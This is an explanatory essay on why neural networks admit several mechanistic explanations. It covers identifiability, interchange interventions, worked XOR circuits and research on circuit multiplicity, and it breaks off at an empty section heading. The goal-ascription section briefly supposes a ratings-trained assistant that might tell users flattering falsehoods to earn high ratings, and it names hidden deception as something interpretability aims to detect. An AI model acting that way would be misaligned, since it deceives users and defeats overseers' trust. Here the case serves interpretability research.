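# Epistemic and metaphysical readings of non-unique explanations of neural networks

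## What does it mean that a network has more than one explanation?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. People design its layout and the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts the numbers in the program, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, and the result can work very well without anyone knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Behavioural study, by contrast, looks only at which outputs follow which inputs.

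Researchers often find several explanations for one behaviour of one network, all of which pass the tests meant to single out the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to check every candidate. The problem also seems to occur in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports mechanisms that are built differently but interchangeable in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternatives are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers should expect a unique description at all.

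When several explanations fit the same network, one of them may be right, and nobody has yet run the test that would show which. Or the explanations may agree about everything that any test could reveal, in which case it is unclear whether any further fact could make one of them right and the others wrong.

### Inside a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a tiny hand-built network for a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The experimenter shows two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. If each object is represented as a 0 or a 1, the right answer is "yes" for the inputs 1,1,0,0 and 1,0,0,1, and "no" for 1,1,0,1.

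The network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights are the same for every input. A unit's activation is the value it passes on for a particular input. In the first hidden layer of this network (the first layer after the input), one unit computes the first object minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. Both activations are zero when the first pair matches. When it does not, only one is positive, because the other unit's sum is negative and becomes zero. Another two units do the same for the second pair, and the later layers combine the four activations into an answer.

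A natural explanation is that the network follows an algorithm that tests whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree. The first result is in the first two hidden units, where equal activations represent a match, and the second is in the other two. Méloux and colleagues call the algorithm the "what" and its location in the network the "where". A mechanistic explanation, in this sense, is an algorithm together with a mapping between its variables and the activations that carry them. Some researchers start with the "where". They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then work out what its parts do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables.

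Behaviour alone would not have been enough to establish the explanation. A different algorithm could compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether those verdicts agree. It would give the same answer on all sixteen possible inputs, because both algorithms amount to answering yes when the number of ones is even. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers often look inside networks for this reason, since most tasks have many possible solutions and success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. Here the activations distinguish the two algorithms. Changing the first pair from 0,0 to 1,1 reverses the comparison between the first object and the third but leaves every hidden activation unchanged, so the hidden layers do not carry that comparison. Ayonrinde and Jaburi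 (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well.

Researchers also test explanations with interventions, in which they set an input, an activation or a weight to a chosen value and record what the network then does. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from a run on another input. Suppose the network has received 1,1,0,1 and answers no. The researcher runs it separately on 1,0,0,1, copies the activations of the first two hidden units, and puts them into the original run. If those units carry the first verdict, this changes that verdict from "match" to "mismatch". The second verdict was already "mismatch", so the answer should change to yes, and it does. Interchange intervention accuracy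 (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's prediction.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and his collaborators examined a network that had learned the matching task from examples, they could not find the two verdicts in separate groups of units. They found them only after rotating the activation space, which means describing a layer by weighted mixtures of its units. The function that re-expresses activations in this way is called an alignment map. A researcher who allows more kinds of alignment map will find more algorithms in the same network, so some of the non-uniqueness may come from the search rather than the network.

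### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations, under stated assumptions, determine its value uniquely. Suppose someone learns only that two numbers add up to 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100. If *a* and *b* fit, then so do *a* + *t* and *b* − *t* for any *t*. Checking the sum again, or more precisely, will not help. Non-identifiability therefore differs from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. All the pairs that fit form an equivalence class, the set of candidates that would produce the same observation.

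One could make the class smaller by adding an assumption, for instance that the numbers are equal, which leaves only 5 and 5, or by making a new kind of observation, such as measuring *a* alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends both approaches for neural networks, but for different problems. When many explanations fit because the observations are too limited, it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation one will admit. When the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, a more targeted intervention is needed. Measuring *a* provides better evidence than assuming equality, because it shows which pair is right, while the assumption selects a pair without testing it.

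Méloux and colleagues call a method of finding explanations identifiable if only one explanation meets its standards, and non-identifiable if two incompatible explanations do. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This strictness matters because many differences between explanations are harmless. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and that no one of these levels has a unique claim to describe the real mechanism. Similarly, a description of a network in terms of layers need not compete with one in terms of single units. The hard cases are explanations at the same level that appear to contradict each other.

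*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the use of identifiability, a concept from statistics, in interpretability as only a conceptual analogy so far. This is because researchers have not yet set up interpretability as an explicit statistical problem, with a defined class of explanations and a defined set of questions for them to answer.

### The readings of a tie

In the puzzle about the sum, we assume that two definite numbers were added, but we cannot simply assume that there is likewise a definite fact about which of a network's rival explanations is correct.

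On the epistemic reading, only one of a network's rival explanations is correct. The others fit the evidence so far only because nobody has yet tried the intervention or the unfamiliar input on which they would fail. Similarly, if a closed box holds either a cup or a bowl of the same weight, two people who have only lifted it may disagree about what is inside, but one of them is right, and opening the box will show who.

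On the metaphysical reading, the rival explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention on the network, so no further experiment could decide between them. What counts as a possible intervention is a technical question, and much depends on the answer. This reading has two versions with very different consequences.

On the no-fact reading, rival explanations of a network are incompatible, but nothing in the world makes one correct rather than the other. Disputes over borderline cases are similar. Two people could agree on exactly how many hairs a balding man has and still disagree about whether he is bald. Their claims contradict each other, but on the usual view of words like "bald", nothing about the man's head makes one claim true and the other false. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes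 W. V. Quine's similar view about translation between languages.

On the notational reading, rival explanations of a network are one account in different symbols, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Two people who report these numbers don't disagree, because multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 turns every true Celsius reading into a true Fahrenheit one. Quine's student Donald Davidson sometimes used this comparison for the indeterminacy of meaning, and *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) examines how far it holds.

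A reasonable first check for telling the two versions apart is whether such a rule exists. No rule turns "he is bald" into "he is not bald" while keeping both true. But people do not always agree on the result of the check. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics as theories that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. Physicists routinely convert one formulation into the other by a standard transformation, so someone could call them two notations for one theory. Whether they are rivals depends on how much of each formulation one takes as a claim about the world.

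Some authors would resist the metaphysical reading altogether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises well contains a single idealised explanation, the ur-explanation, which researchers should try to recover. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science: if a theory keeps predicting new observations correctly, it would be a miracle for it to be far from the truth. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer and holds up under intervention, it probably matches what the network does. This is a good reason to trust an explanation that succeeds where its competitors fail, but a much weaker reason to believe that only one explanation can succeed, because the argument would support two incompatible explanations if they did equally well. Williams and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, rejecting the search for one true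 decomposition of a network. They would judge decompositions by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

### An object with nothing hidden

In most sciences, the epistemic reading would be the default. When two neuroscientists disagree about a brain circuit, for example, there are nearly always cells that neither has been able to record. Geiger and colleagues imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to observe and alter brain activity, and remark that researchers already have this power over artificial networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list what it includes. Researchers know the weights and architecture before they begin, can compute the output for any input, and can intervene anywhere in the network with any precision. Their observations are exact, and their experiments repeat perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this situation to that of a physicist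 who knows every particle in the universe and can move each atom at will.

All this knowledge belongs to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the implementation level, which concerns how a computation is physically or arithmetically carried out. Marr distinguished it from the algorithmic level, which concerns the procedure and its representations, and from the computational level, which concerns what the procedure is for. A neural network's implementation level is fully known. A complete list of every multiplication and addition that led from an input to its output is an explanation at this level, and it has no rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that such a list amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, and that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating. Rival explanations appear when researchers look for a shorter one that a person could understand.

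The epistemic reading remains possible even when researchers have full access to a network, because they can run any test but not every test. A layer of 300 units has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, so researchers sample, and they may miss an intervention that would be decisive. The results of the interventions they do run can also be ambiguous. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that the same effect can fit different accounts of what a part does. When researchers disable one component of a language model, for example, later components may partly make up for the loss, so the change in output reflects the response of the whole network as well as the job of the missing part. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to first work out where the rival accounts make conflicting predictions, and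 then design an intervention to test those predictions.

Full access to a network changes what researchers can be uncertain about. Two researchers can have the same weights and activations, agree on every number, and still disagree about which algorithm the network runs. They are then more like people who have counted every hair on a man's head but disagree about whether he is bald than like people guessing what is in a closed box.

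### Why goals raise the stakes

Much of the practical interest in these readings comes from goal ascriptions, which are claims that a system pursues a particular goal. Researchers often write the goal as a reward or utility function, which scores each outcome by how strongly the system favours it. Barez and colleagues list intents that don't show in a model's outputs, such as deception, among the things that most require mechanistic methods. A developer who looks inside a model for its goal and finds two candidates that fit equally well needs to know whether the tie reflects missing evidence or the lack of a single correct answer.

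Suppose a company has trained an assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant has been helpful in every conversation so far. We could explain its behavior by saying that it aims to help users or that it aims for high ratings. These aims would lead to different behavior when a flattering falsehood would earn a better rating than the truth. The non-uniqueness is therefore epistemic, and the right response is to run more experiments, starting with conversations of that kind.

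If one utility function assigns every outcome double the number that another does, the two rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way. A system that maximises one therefore also maximises the other. The two functions differ only in notation, so a developer who doesn't know which one the system "really" has isn't missing any information.

A no-fact tie would be stranger. Two ascriptions would be incompatible as accounts of what the system wants, yet no situation or intervention could distinguish them, so further experiments would not help. The developer could still predict what the system will do, since both ascriptions imply the same behavior in every situation, but would have no basis for assuring anyone that it has one goal rather than the other.

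Mistaking two rival explanations for two notations of the same explanation can be more harmful than the reverse. For example, a developer who treats "wants to help" and "wants high ratings" as two notations for the same goal will skip the test that could have exposed a dangerous difference. Treating two notations as rivals only wastes some computing time.

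## When do two explanations agree on every intervention?

Two explanations of a network can agree on one set of tests and disagree on a larger one. The claim that no test distinguishes them therefore means little until someone specifies which interventions are allowed and what is recorded after each one. This record, called the read-out, might be the network's yes-or-no answer or the exact number that determines it.

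For an intervention *i*, let N(*i*) be the network's read-out and E(*i*) the read-out that explanation E predicts. Two explanations E and F are in the same equivalence class, relative to a set of interventions, if E(*i*) = F(*i*) for every *i* in the set. Researchers mostly care about the class whose predictions match the network's read-outs, so that E(*i*) = N(*i*) for every *i* in the set.

Adding interventions can remove explanations from that class but never add any, because an explanation that matches the network on every intervention in the larger set also matches it on every intervention in the smaller one. A finer read-out works the same way. For example, explanations that agree on the exact output must also agree on whether it exceeds 0.5, but the reverse doesn't hold.

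*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the result about adding interventions only for cases where at least one candidate explanation matches the network exactly. When none does, researchers rank candidates by their average score, and extra tests can create a tie. Suppose one explanation passes 95 of 100 tests and another passes 90. If the first passes only five of the next ten and the second passes all ten, both end with 100 out of 110.

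The paper's worked example is a network that copies one input bit to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, a researcher sets the units outside it to zero and compares the output with the full network's. On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and the pair all reproduce the network's behaviour. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. No preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

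If we give the network the input 0 and force A to 1, it outputs 1. The circuit with B alone predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone for the same reason. Only the circuit with both A and B passes this larger set of tests, and the preference for small circuits had excluded it.

### From familiar inputs to edited weights

Researchers can choose among roughly five sets of interventions, each of which contains the one before.

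The smallest set contains the network's training examples and similar inputs. A larger set contains every input the network can accept, including strings of text that nobody would write. Interchange interventions extend this set further. They include every ordinary run, since copying an activation from a run on the same input leaves the run unchanged. They also produce combinations of activations that no single input produces, although each individual activation still has a value that some input gives it.

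If researchers drop that last restriction, they can set activations to any value. Finally, they can edit the weights, which changes the rule a unit uses to compute its value instead of setting the value directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls fixing a value a hard intervention and replacing a rule a soft one. Hard interventions are a special case of soft ones, because fixing a value is the same as replacing the rule with one that always returns that value.

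There is no obvious limit on how wide a range of interventions to allow. Geiger and colleagues define a still wider kind, which turns a model's existing rules into new ones. If these interventions can act on all the variables at once, they include every way of turning one model into another with the same variables. A researcher could then turn a network that compares objects into one that adds numbers, and predictions about the result would no longer test an account of the original. "Every possible intervention" therefore has to mean every intervention in some narrower set.

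Larger sets of interventions also have a drawback. An activation far outside its normal range can push later layers into states they never enter in ordinary use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an illusion of this sort, in which overwriting part of a layer gives a plausible result only because the new values activate an alternate pathway. An explanation that fails on strange activations fails as an account of the whole network, but it may still describe well what the network does with normal inputs. Researchers who want only that have some reason to prefer the smaller set.

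### An XOR network worked in full

The exclusive-or function, XOR, returns 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in networks trained on functions of this kind, but a hand-built network makes it possible to follow every step. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, as the units of the matching network did. On the input 0,0 both hidden units are 0, and so is the output. On 0,1 and 1,0 the first unit is 1, the second is 0, and the output is 1. On 1,1 the first unit is 2, the second is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If we count any output above 0.5 as a yes, the network computes XOR correctly on all four inputs.

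The logic explanation is that the network computes "OR and not AND". The unit h1 carries OR, with 0 as false and anything larger as true, and h2 carries AND. The counting explanation is that the network counts the ones and subtracts twice AND, with the count in h1 and AND in h2. Both explanations give the right answer on every input.

"OR and AND" and "count and AND" are hard to tell apart on inputs because the count equals OR plus AND on all four inputs, where true is 1 and false is 0. The sums are 0 + 0, 1 + 0 (twice) and 1 + 1. Someone who had seen only ordinary runs might reasonably conclude that the two pairs were different notations for the same state.

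Interchange interventions can break the rule that relates h1 to h2 on ordinary inputs. On those inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 takes the values 0 and 1, but only three of the six possible combinations occur. By copying activations between runs, a researcher can produce all six.

| h1 | h2 | Occurs on an ordinary input? | Network's raw output | Logic explanation predicts | Counting explanation predicts | Answer at the 0.5 threshold |
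|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | −2 | 0 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 2 | 0 | no | 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If the researcher records only the yes-or-no answer, the two explanations still agree on all six combinations and are correct each time, so both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But their predictions for the raw output can differ. Running the network on 1,0 with the value of h1 copied from a run on 1,1 gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The output is 2, as the counting explanation predicts. The logic explanation predicts 1, because OR is true and AND is false, just as in an ordinary run on 1,0.

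A defender of the logic explanation could fairly reply that it covers only the answer, not the number behind it. But the explanation still predicts the wrong answer when h1 is set to 3 and h2 to 1. The output is 3 − 2 = 1, which counts as a yes, while the logic explanation predicts a no because AND is true. The defender could then decline to make claims about h1 = 3, since no input produces that value. Both replies keep the explanation in the class by removing tests from the set.

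Editing a weight shows the difference on an ordinary input. Changing the −2 in the last line to −1 raises the output on 1,1 to 2 − 1 = 1, which counts as yes, so the network now computes OR. The counting explanation predicts this, because subtracting 1 from a count of two leaves 1. The logic explanation makes no prediction until someone adds a claim about how strongly AND counts against OR. The obvious addition, that h1 contributes 1 whenever OR is true, gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is the wrong answer.

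A third explanation restates the counting explanation with the count in half-units, so that two ones make a count of 4. The variable is now 2·h1, and the output is half of it minus twice AND. At h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, the half-unit count is 4 and the predicted output is 4/2 − 0 = 2. At h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, the count is 6 and the predicted output is 6/2 − 2 = 1. In this notational case, the two explanations agree under every setting of the units and every change to the weights, because they differ only in the scale of the variable.

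### More tests or different tests

Engineers and biologists faced the same problem long before anyone studied neural networks in this way. In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept of structural identifiability to ask how much one can learn about a system's internal structure from its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal connections. They focused especially on compartmental models, which describe how material moves between connected parts of a system.

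*Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways an experiment can fail to determine a quantity in a model. A quantity is structurally non-identifiable if different values of it, with suitable changes elsewhere in the model, predict exactly the same measurements. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, every pair with that sum fits equally well, however extreme the numbers, and only a new kind of measurement can narrow them down. A quantity is practically non-identifiable if it has a single best value but the data are too few or too noisy to rule out arbitrarily high values, arbitrarily low values, or both. More or better data can solve this second problem.

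One example is a model of a signalling pathway in cells. Instruments measure two protein levels in arbitrary units, and four of the model's parameters are structurally non-identifiable: a starting concentration, a reaction rate and two factors that convert concentrations into instrument readings. Doubling the starting concentration and halving the other three leaves every predicted reading unchanged, so the readings cannot determine the four values.

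Structural non-identifiability can be epistemic rather than metaphysical. "Structural" means only that a given kind of measurement can never distinguish the explanations. The cells had a definite concentration of the protein all along, and an instrument with absolute units would measure it. Similarly, the XOR network has only four inputs, and a researcher could run them a million times without separating the logic explanation from the counting one. The tie is structural relative to inputs, but it is still epistemic, because the researcher can distinguish the two explanations by copying one activation and reading the raw output.

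Artificial networks have no measurement noise, so the closest equivalent to practical non-identifiability is having too few runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a finite sample of input pairs, and often from a partly random search for the mapping, but typically report it as a single number. Error bars would show whether one explanation really scores higher than another, but they could not help choose between explanations with exactly equal scores.

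The paper's title refers to a related failure. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found apparent responses in its brain because their analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper reports a similar check on BERT, a language model. Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of a film review from every layer of the trained model much better than chance, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Tests this weak leave a very large equivalence class of explanations, including the explanation that training contributed nothing to the result.

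Causal questions show most clearly why we sometimes need different tests rather than more of them. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), uses the standard example of two correlated variables, A and B, where A may cause B or something else may cause both. No number of observations of A and B can settle which is true, but changing A and watching B can. The two hidden units of the XOR network, h1 and h2, are an example. On every input, h2 equals h1 − 1, or zero if that is negative, so recordings alone would fit the theory that h1 drives h2. But if we force h1 to 0 on the input 1,1, h2 stays at 1, because the inputs drive both units. In this network, the wiring diagram would also have shown that h1 doesn't drive h2, since neither unit feeds into the other.

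Joshi and colleagues want researchers who make a claim about a network to state the exact quantity they are after (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class of explanations that their evidence does not rule out. If a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to refuse. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions of the test, though another part of the model might have the same effect.

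A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. The study attributed this to the young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results. The figure is better evidence of ambiguity than of error, because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely.

How small the class needs to be depends on what the researcher wants to do, so a class with many explanations can still be small enough for some purposes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing a network's internal variables up to an affine transformation (a reversible linear remixing plus a constant shift) is enough to sort inputs into two groups. Editing one item of a model's knowledge requires more, because the researcher has to find the variable for that item and change it without changing related ones.

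They illustrate the general point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look the same, weigh the same and feel the same when picked up, but a magnet reveals the difference. The example gives a good reason not to infer that two explanations are the same just because no test has yet distinguished them. It cannot show that some further test would distinguish every such pair, because it begins with filings that really differ. The counting explanation and its half-unit version, by contrast, would be two descriptions of the same thing.

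### The same test in different variables

So far, "the same intervention" has meant the same setting of h1 and h2. But explanations also have their own variables, and the same instruction about those variables can require different settings of the network under different explanations. For example, "set the count to 2" means h1 = 2 on the counting explanation and h1 = 1 on the half-unit version. Nobody would call the different outputs a disagreement, because the translation between the two is obvious.

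A less obvious case comes from changing the logic explanation, which failed because it placed OR in h1. The difference h1 − h2 also matches OR, since it is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 on the other three inputs, where h1 and h2 are 1 and 0 or 2 and 1. Suppose h1 − h2 carries OR, h2 carries AND, and the output is OR minus AND. Since (h1 − h2) − h2 = h1 − 2·h2, this relocated explanation gives the network's exact output for every value of h1 and h2. It therefore always agrees with the counting explanation, even at h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, where it predicts 2 − 1 = 1.

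The two explanations predict different outputs when AND is switched on and nothing else is changed, but both predictions are correct because they concern different interventions. Suppose the network is run on 1,0. In the counting explanation, changing nothing else means keeping the count at 1, so h2 is set to 1, h1 stays at 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1. In the relocated explanation, it means keeping OR at 1, so h2 is set to 1, h1 is raised to 2 to preserve their difference, and the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

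Geiger and colleagues define translation between models precisely, using two maps. The map τ (tau) turns each state of the first model into a state of the second, and ω (omega) does the same for interventions. The translation succeeds if intervening on the first model and then translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the second model. When τ pairs the states one to one, they regard the models as two equivalent descriptions of the same causal setup. Their example is a small network that computes AND, with two hidden variables that carry the input bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the axes back loses no information and gives a model with one bit in each variable.

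The translation can also lose detail, as when a description of a computer's individual bits is translated into a description of the program they carry out. The original logic explanation is a less detailed translation of the counting one in this sense, provided the read-out is only the yes-or-no answer. Merging the counts 1 and 2 into "true" turns "count" into "OR" and leaves all six answers unchanged. The two explanations are not notational variants, because "true" doesn't determine the count. The counting explanation contains an extra claim, which the raw output confirms.

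The problem is harder when comparing two different networks, because they may have no units in common. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method, Congruity, can test whether two networks share an explanation before anyone knows what it is. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour, and checks whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the networks share an explanation, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

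Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. They also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which the model must identify which of two people received something. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

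These results are evidence that networks with the same behaviour can differ internally, and that a test can detect the difference without a list of candidate algorithms. The method measures similarity by how well a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's. The XOR example shows a limit of this measure. A network with one unit for OR and one for AND gets a perfect score against the network above, because the count equals OR plus AND on ordinary inputs. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks the two networks really differ.

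The definition of equivalence also depends on which mappings between algorithm and network one allows. The network with units for OR and AND has no single unit for the count, so the counting explanation doesn't fit if each variable must correspond to one unit. It does fit if a variable can correspond to a mixture of units, because the sum of the two units gives the count.

Sun and Toneva prove that the choice must be restricted. If any level of detail is allowed, two networks share an explanation whenever they have the same input-output behaviour, since each can be described as a single step from input to output. Requiring more detail doesn't solve the problem, because two circuits with the same behaviour can always be matched state for state, as long as each contains at least one part that makes no difference to the output. The proof relies on a one-to-one pairing between the points of a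 line and the points of a plane that scrambles them completely. Another theorem they cite shows that, under mild assumptions and with no limits on the mapping, even an algorithm unrelated to a network's workings can be made to fit the network.

They conclude that researchers have to choose a level of detail before they compare explanations, and accept that one circuit will have different explanations at different levels. A one-to-one translation therefore does not show that two explanations differ only in notation. Doubling a count clearly changes only the notation, while scrambling a line into a plane clearly changes more than that. The relocated explanation is harder to classify, because its translation is a single subtraction and it is correct for every setting of the two units, but it locates OR in a quantity that no single unit computes.

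## Are the many circuits found for one behaviour really rivals?

The clearest evidence of non-uniqueness comes from networks small enough to search completely. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates, functions like XOR that turn two bits into one. Their worked example has two hidden layers of three units each, so it has only 18 connections.

The researchers searched in two directions. One search started with the "where". They took each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, deleted everything else, and ran that part on XOR examples. A circuit that made no mistakes counted as perfect, and they then looked for every way to interpret it as a set of logic gates, one per unit. The other search started with the "what". They took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and checked every possible group of units for its intermediate steps. A mapping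 from steps to units counted as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

One XOR network had 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced its behaviour, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. The researchers tested only two formulas on the network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. ("Minimal" means the count leaves out any mapping that a more inclusive one already covers.) So more than one algorithm fits the network, and the same algorithm can fit in several places.

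As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, though only up to four gates. Spare capacity would explain both trends, because a large network learning one simple gate has more units it could do without than a network learning four.

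Training doesn't seem to be why a network has several explanations, because untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several. The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

All these counts rest on a narrow set of interventions. The circuit search used ordinary examples of the task and checked only whether the answer was right. It also ran each circuit alone, so it couldn't show what the circuit does while the rest of the network is active. The mapping search intervened on the full network, but only on the units included in a mapping, and only with values from other inputs. Neither search set activations to arbitrary values or edited weights, so explanations that fit equally well here could still make different predictions about those tests.

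### Tests that could break the ties

The next step for circuits is to repeat the test that settled the example of units A and B, by intervening on a unit that only one circuit includes while the rest of the network is running. If the network's answer changes, the circuit without that unit is incomplete, even though it works alone. Many of the 85 circuits probably differ in only a few places, since they all draw on the same 18 connections.

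A single intervention can be enough to tell two interpretations apart. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. The first two assign the same gates to every hidden unit and differ only about the output. If P and Q are the two units in the last hidden layer, the output is "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. These differ only when P and Q are both false, so an intervention that makes both false would distinguish them.

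| P | Q | Inputs that produce this | "Not P" predicts | "Q and not P" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0,0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0,1 and 1,0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

Both interpretations pass because no ordinary input produces the bottom row. But a researcher could run the network on 0,1, where P is 0 and Q is 1, and replace Q's value with its value from a run on 1,1. P and Q would then both be 0, and the interpretations would predict opposite answers.

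Other interpretations on the list differ in where the line between 0 and 1 falls. Q's activation is low on input 1,1, middling on 0,0 and high on 0,1. The middle value counts as 1 under some interpretations and as 0 under others. Copying that value into a run on 0,1 would show how the output unit responds to it.

Some of the ties between algorithms are only notational. The same network fits four of the 56 XOR formulas that the researchers tried. One is "OR and NAND", where NAND is true unless both inputs are 1. Another is "neither AND nor NOR", where NOR is true only if both inputs are 0. The second formula puts AND in the unit where the first puts NAND, and NOR in the unit where the first puts OR. Each change only swaps the labels 0 and 1 on a unit's output, so no intervention on these units could separate the two explanations. The remaining two formulas place an extra step in the second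 hidden layer, and interventions could check that claim.

When two mappings differ in location, the missing test is to check one mapping's predictions on the other's units. Both mappings of "OR and NAND" onto the network place NAND in the same unit, but one places OR in the left unit of the first hidden layer and the other places it in the right. A researcher could run the network on 0,1 and give the left unit the value it has on 0,0. The answer should change from 1 to 0 if only the left unit carries OR, and stay at 1 if only the right unit does. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't make this comparison, because it tests each mapping only on its own units. Both mappings scored 100%, which suggests that changing either unit can change the answer. If so, a better explanation would include both units.

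### Redundancy and rivalry

Two explanations of a network can both be true if the network is redundant, meaning that it does the same job in two ways. If a building has an east lift and a west lift that both go to the fifth floor, discovering the west lift gives no reason to doubt that the east lift works. Explanations are rivals only if they can't both be true, like the claims "the east lift is the only way up" and "the west lift is the only way up". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the philosophical term "overdetermination" for redundancy like that of its units A and B.

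Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even if both placements work. This makes sense if each explanation is presented as complete, and they point out that published papers often use phrases like "the circuit" for a behaviour. But if the network has two working pathways, both explanations are then false, because each leaves one out. Both are true if they are presented only as showing that a certain pathway exists and works. In either case there is a fact about the network, and we don't have to choose between the two pathways.

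The interpretations "not P" and "Q and not P" are real rivals, because they make opposite predictions about the same two units. Of the four kinds of multiplicity, the counts of circuits and locations are therefore the most likely to include redundancy.

To establish that two circuits are redundant, a researcher needs to show that each works alone, and also to disable one in the full network, then the other, then both. If the circuits are redundant, the behaviour should persist when either one is disabled but not when both are.

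### Circuits that barely overlap

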